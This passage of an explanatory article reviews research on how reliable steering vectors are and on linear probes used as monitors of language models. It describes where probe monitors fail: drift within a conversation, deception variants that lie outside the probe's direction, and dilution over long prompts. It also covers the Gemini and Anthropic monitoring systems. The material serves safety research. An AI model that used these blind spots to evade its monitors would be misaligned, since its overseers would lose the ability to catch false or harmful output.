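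The effect of steering could also reverse. Adding a separate direction, found just before the answer, usually made the model more likely to answer "Yes". It still did so after the conversation about consciousness, but after the chakra conversation it made "Yes" less likely. The probe's reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The study covered only a few conversations, some deliberately extreme, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

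Changes during a conversation are harder for a monitor to handle than changes from further training, because a developer can refit a probe whenever the model changes but not in the middle of each conversation. A monitor that flagged false statements by their position on this direction could miss false claims about chakras just when the model had begun to make them.

### From one input to another

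Steering vectors are also unreliable on individual questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. It measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that showed the desired behaviour, relative to the other answer. In several sets, steering lowered this relative score on almost half of the questions.

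Willingness to accept correction was one of the easier behaviours to steer. A preference for immediate rewards was much harder, and the questions testing it tended to fall into two groups that steering affected differently. For some of the harder behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on one of the two groups.

The form of the answers explained part of the variation. The models were often easier to steer when the desired answer was "Yes" instead of "No", or when it was labelled with a particular letter, although the researchers had balanced both in the examples used to compute the vectors. Steering mostly still worked, though less well on average, when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. It carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a drawback because people mainly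 want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't show by itself.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later gave a fuller count for Llama 2 7B. Across 36 behaviours, steering had the wrong effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. The average can still look good. For example, if steering raises the desired answer's relative score by 2 on two-thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is +1. However, the wrong effects counted include very small changes in the score, many of which wouldn't alter the model's answer.

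Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. This may be why behaviours with several parts are hard to steer. If two kinds of example need opposite changes, the average change can help one kind and harm the other. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model might represent some of the behaviours they couldn't steer as several separate behaviours.

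Two more recent papers explain the problem by the geometry around the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes it to components of the vector whose effects vary erratically between inputs, and proposes removing them. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), concepts can be linear and still overlap, so the effect of steering depends on the input.

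*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviours in free-form answers from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
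| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This fits the reasoning result, where a fixed vector could trigger a calculation but not contain its steps. Only part of the ranking held when they varied the steering strength. Familiar characters then reached higher scores than personality traits, but public figures still did worst. Steering also reduced the average coherence of the answers to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, so a high trait score doesn't mean an answer was useful.

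It would help to know in advance which vectors will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several predictors on six models and 38 datasets. The best was

‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where μ is the difference in means, and the two terms below the line are the total variances of the activations with and without the property. It had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering. Bas and Novak, by contrast, found that the difference between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (−0.045).

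The two results may be compatible. If μ has length 5, the measure is 0.5 when the variances add up to 50, but 0.125 when they add up to 200. Bas and Novak's measure didn't take the variances into account. Bhattarai and Alhanai's predictor may also work less well for ordinary writing, because they measured changes in the scores of multiple-choice answers, whereas Bas and Novak scored free-form text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) takes a more direct approach by predicting from a model's activations whether a particular steering attempt will succeed, before the model has written its full answer.

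Testing a vector on one model isn't enough either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.

### Probes as monitors

A monitor that uses one direction can detect a property in conditions close to those where researchers found the direction. It can also detect new variants that share enough of that direction, but it misses variants that don't. Suppose three kinds of deception add (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to an activation, and a developer has equal numbers of examples of the first two. The difference in means between those examples and honest text points along (0.71, 0.71, 0). The first two kinds each have a projection of 0.71 onto this direction, but the third has a projection of zero, the same as honest text. Real directions usually overlap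 more than this. Even so, probes for ordinary truths did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, and post-training seemed to make this worse.

AI companies use probes mainly because they require very little extra computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers trained the three probes in the table on short prompts only, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify the same prompts.

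| Monitor | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe's failure on long prompts probably comes from averaging. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but −0.99 in a 100,000-token prompt. The second probe also uses a single direction but takes the highest running average, which avoids this dilution. The direction evidently still carried information about harmfulness in long prompts. However, more tokens mean more chances for a harmless passage to score highly, so the second probe flagged many more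 ordinary prompts.

The chosen probe kept both kinds of error on long prompts fairly low, although each of the other two probes made fewer errors of one kind. It passes each activation through a small neural network and combines ten sets of weights, so it is no longer a single direction. Another solution, adding long prompts to the training data, cut one probe's miss rate on harmful long prompts from 88% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. No single monitor was best on every type of prompt.

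Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

In 2025, Anthropic also compared linear probes with partly retrained models as monitors that need little computation. The best method added about one layer's worth of computation and performed slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens all conversations and sends suspicious ones to a stronger combination of a probe and a classifier. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87%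 fewer than its predecessor. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system.

These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how well the first probe would work alone. The second stage makes the first probe's false alarms less harmful, because a flagged conversation gets another check instead of an immediate refusal. It can't correct the first probe's misses, since it only checks conversations that the probe flags. A developer can reduce those misses by setting a low cut-off, but only for harmful requests that produce at least a weak signal on the probe.
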